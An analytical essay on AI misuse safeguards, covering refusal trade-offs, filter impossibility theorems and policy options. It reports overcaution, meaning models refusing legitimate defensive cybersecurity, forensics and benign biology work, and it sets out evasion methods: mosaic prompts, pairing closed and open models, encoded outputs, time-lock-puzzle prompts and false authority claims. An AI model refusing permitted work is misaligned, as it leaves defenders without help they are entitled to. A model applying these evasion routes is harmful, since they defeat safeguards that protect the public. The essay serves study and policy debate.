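If one in 1,000 people making a request intends misuse, refusing them all is justified only when the harm from helping the one misuser is more than 999 times the harm from refusing a legitimate user. A request for a port scan probably doesn't meet that threshold, while a request for detailed help with a pandemic virus could easily meet it.

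In an earlier essay, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar credit RLHF with largely stopping chatbots from producing offensive text for users who had not asked for it, which made products like ChatGPT possible. But they call it pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, since that person can use an open model and pay someone to fine-tune its refusals away. They think it still helps against casual users, such as a teenager who wants to generate bullying messages, because such users don't modify the products they use.

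### Harmful projects made of harmless questions

A user can also deliberately hide the context by splitting a project into parts, which *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls a mosaic prompt. Malicious software can consist largely of functions that ordinary software also needs, and a user can ask for each one in a separate conversation. Each answer is acceptable on its own, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time finds nothing to block. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, and not every attacker will.

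Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split tasks between two models. A strong closed model did the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker open model did the easy but harmful part. One set of 300 tasks required code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at most about 3% of the time. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, although Claude wrote nothing harmful.

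The benefit varied a lot. Mixtral, another open model, succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude's help. GPT-4 graded the results, and all these models are now old. But success generally rose as both models became more capable, so the method should still work with current ones.

Oathout and colleagues, who test models for Scale AI, score each conversation as a whole. They count a tool as delivered if three partial answers add up to a working one. This catches a project split up within one conversation, but not one spread across several accounts or companies.

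### What the impossibility theorems prove

Glukhov and colleagues have tried to prove that filters must sometimes fail. They start from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Filtering malicious code is a similar task. They acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right about every program, and a filter can be useful even if it makes some mistakes.

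Glukhov and colleagues' second result concerns encoded answers. They prove that a filter must allow everything or nothing if it has to block any text a user could decode into a forbidden one. Suppose a model can produce only four texts, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. If a user tells the model to swap A with D, the model outputs A and the user reads it as D. Another user could swap B or C with D instead, so the filter has to block all four.

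The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user chooses and that the filter checks only the output, without access to the code. The strict result therefore does not cover a filter that also reads the prompt, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, because the prompt may show the user setting up the code.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about prompt filters. The theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a long computation to solve. In a standard puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. They start with r and, t times in a row, square the current number and keep its remainder after division by n. The setter chose the two primes p and q that multiply to give n, so they can take a shortcut and replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after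 division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 10, ten rounds of squaring give 16. The setter knows that 33 is 3 × 11, so (p − 1)(q − 1) is 2 × 10 = 20. The exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, so the setter can get the same answer by calculating 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is too large for anyone else to find its factors, and t can be as large as the setter likes.

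Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to lock a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs for much less time cannot solve it, so it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which every such filter fails.

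The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. The second assumption is realistic, since companies want cheap filters. But the theorem also requires a model built to find and solve hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. It does not show that the attack would work on any model on sale. Two of their other theorems cover more powerful filters, but only if the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses.

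A further theorem covers output filters, even those that run for longer than the model. It assumes that neither the model nor the filter can check directly whether an answer is harmful. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. They say that building an output filter is trivial if harm is easy to recognise in the answer itself.

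They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that the model's judgement has to be part of its intelligence. But showing that outside filters can fail does not show that safeguards inside the model would succeed. The theorems also do not cover probes, which read the activations of a model that has already done the hard computation. Glukhov and colleagues leave out methods based on internal representations too, though they expect guarantees for such methods to be hard to establish.

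An internal safeguard may work better than a filter when a user disguises a request, but not when a user asks for a phishing email, because that request has no hidden meaning to detect.

### What imperfect safeguards can do

A safeguard can still be worth having if it makes misuse take more time or resources. Siddiqui and colleagues argue this in response to the objection that dangerous knowledge is too entangled with other knowledge to remove. Most realistic attackers have limited resources, so making misuse harder stops many of them even if a determined state gets through.

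How much misuse a model's refusal prevents depends on which other models the attacker can use. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful and usable help on 44% of them. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. An attacker refused by a closed model can turn to an open one, so the refusal mainly denies them help that the open model can't yet give. Open models are months behind the best closed ones, so this protection is real but temporary.

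Refusals also work better where few legitimate users need the answer. Marshall and colleagues sort biology questions into three sets. The narrowest covers topics such as evading the checks on synthetic DNA orders, and they want models to refuse these questions from general users. The second covers dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses, which they would open to verified scientists. The third covers harmless biology, and they want models to always answer these questions, including general ones about dangerous subjects.

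They argue that the first set is a tiny fraction of biology, so refusing to help with it does little harm to science. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Oathout and colleagues say that the people who ask AI models for this kind of help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders.

### The price of a wide safety margin

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on their questions without using jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the 398 questions in the two riskier sets, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the 144 harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98%. Claude's mistakes were mostly on subjects close to the boundary, so they don't mean it refused a quarter of ordinary biology questions.

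A model can become more cautious without refusing many more harmless questions. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% on the riskier questions and barely changed on the harmless ones. It still refused far fewer of the riskier questions than Claude did, and those it still answers may be harder to separate from harmless ones.

Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 requests to help with protein design. Each task came in three versions, which differed mainly in whether the protein came from a human, a dangerous microbe or a source under stricter controls. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The researchers argue that this rate says little about judgement, and use another measure:

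J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model that refuses 95% of both kinds of request scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, though it ranked seventh in overall refusals. But the dual-use requests also described legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, so a model can raise its score by refusing useful work.

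*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from student teams defending live systems in a cybersecurity competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, if vague answers count as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure. When a request contained words such as "exploit", the models refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest.

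Requests from students who said they had permission were refused more often (21.8%) than the others (11.6%). When the researchers removed these statements from refused requests and tried again, the rate fell to 13.7%, though some of the drop may come from chance variation between attempts. A model has some reason to distrust such statements, because anyone can type one. In FAR.AI's test, a false claim of special authority got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost every time.

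Newer models still block some defensive work. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, and the company wanted to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华卫, 2026), the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face has not named those models. It switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company's account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), confirms that it used GLM 5.2.

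*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is named for the delays that restrictive models cause security teams during an attack. The problem also affects routine maintenance. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes how Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix in the engineer's own product before Claude Code's safeguards stopped the work. Such accounts show that the problem isn't confined to models from 2024, but not how often it occurs.

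### Finding out who is asking

If the model lacks only the knowledge of who the user is, a company can try to find out, as Anthropic does with its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI does with Trusted Access for Cyber. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that verified professionals get fewer automatic refusals, while bans on clearly harmful activity remain. OpenAI requires further approval for riskier work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw under controlled conditions. Defenders need to do this work because it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, according to Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group.

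Verification has its own drawbacks. techtipsy complains that applicants to Anthropic's programme must wait several business days, show identification and give up any exemption from data retention, and may still be turned down. InternetUA reports that even verified researchers can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Some teams have moved to open models that run on their own machines, partly to keep undisclosed flaws, which can be worth millions of dollars, in-house. Verification also confirms only a person's identity, so that person can still misuse the answer or lose control of the account.

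Companies can learn more from an account's activity over time than from a single request. Suppose, as before, that one user in 1,000 is a criminal, and that criminals are 1.5 times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. One such request barely changes the odds that the user is a criminal. After 20 independent requests of this kind, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the user is more likely than not to be a criminal.

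This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far easier to identify malicious accounts afterwards than to build safety into a model. Investigators may also have a real attack as evidence of intent, and the prospect of prosecution may deter some people. But the harm may already have happened by the time investigators identify an account. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts, and nobody can review how people use a downloaded model.

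### Three policies

Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment, as they use the term, depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as education or research. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, such as a ban on detailed help with making human pathogens more lethal. Developers would enforce these limits through the training data, the model and the system around it. Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that these limits cause most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment.

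Fixed limits suit the narrowest of Marshall and colleagues' three sets but not port scans, because a limit that ignores context would block defenders as well as attackers.

Companies also differ on which questions their models should refuse. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 riskier questions, so an attacker would rarely need to try another model. Even with only four leading closed models to choose from, an attacker could get answers to about 60% of the questions, although Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. The researchers propose their questions as the basis for a shared minimum standard.

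GovAI wants a standard to cover more than refusals. Companies would report results on shared tests together with their false-positive rates on harmless prompts, which would make over-refusal visible. They would report separately on each major version of a product, since the same model may have different safeguards for different customers. Vetted researchers would get wider access under extra oversight. Such a standard could narrow the gaps between closed models, but it would not change the copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 that people already have. It would matter most for abilities that open models still lack.

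Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Red-teaming would give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that discovered a powerful attack it could not prevent would have to admit to selling a dangerous product. They accept that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society.

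Defences outside the model also have to keep up with attackers. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little to the risk of automated searches for software flaws. Oathout and colleagues report that models could complete 9% of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. Defenders will increasingly need capable models of their own to respond in time, so a policy that relies on outside defences works badly if the best models refuse to help defenders.
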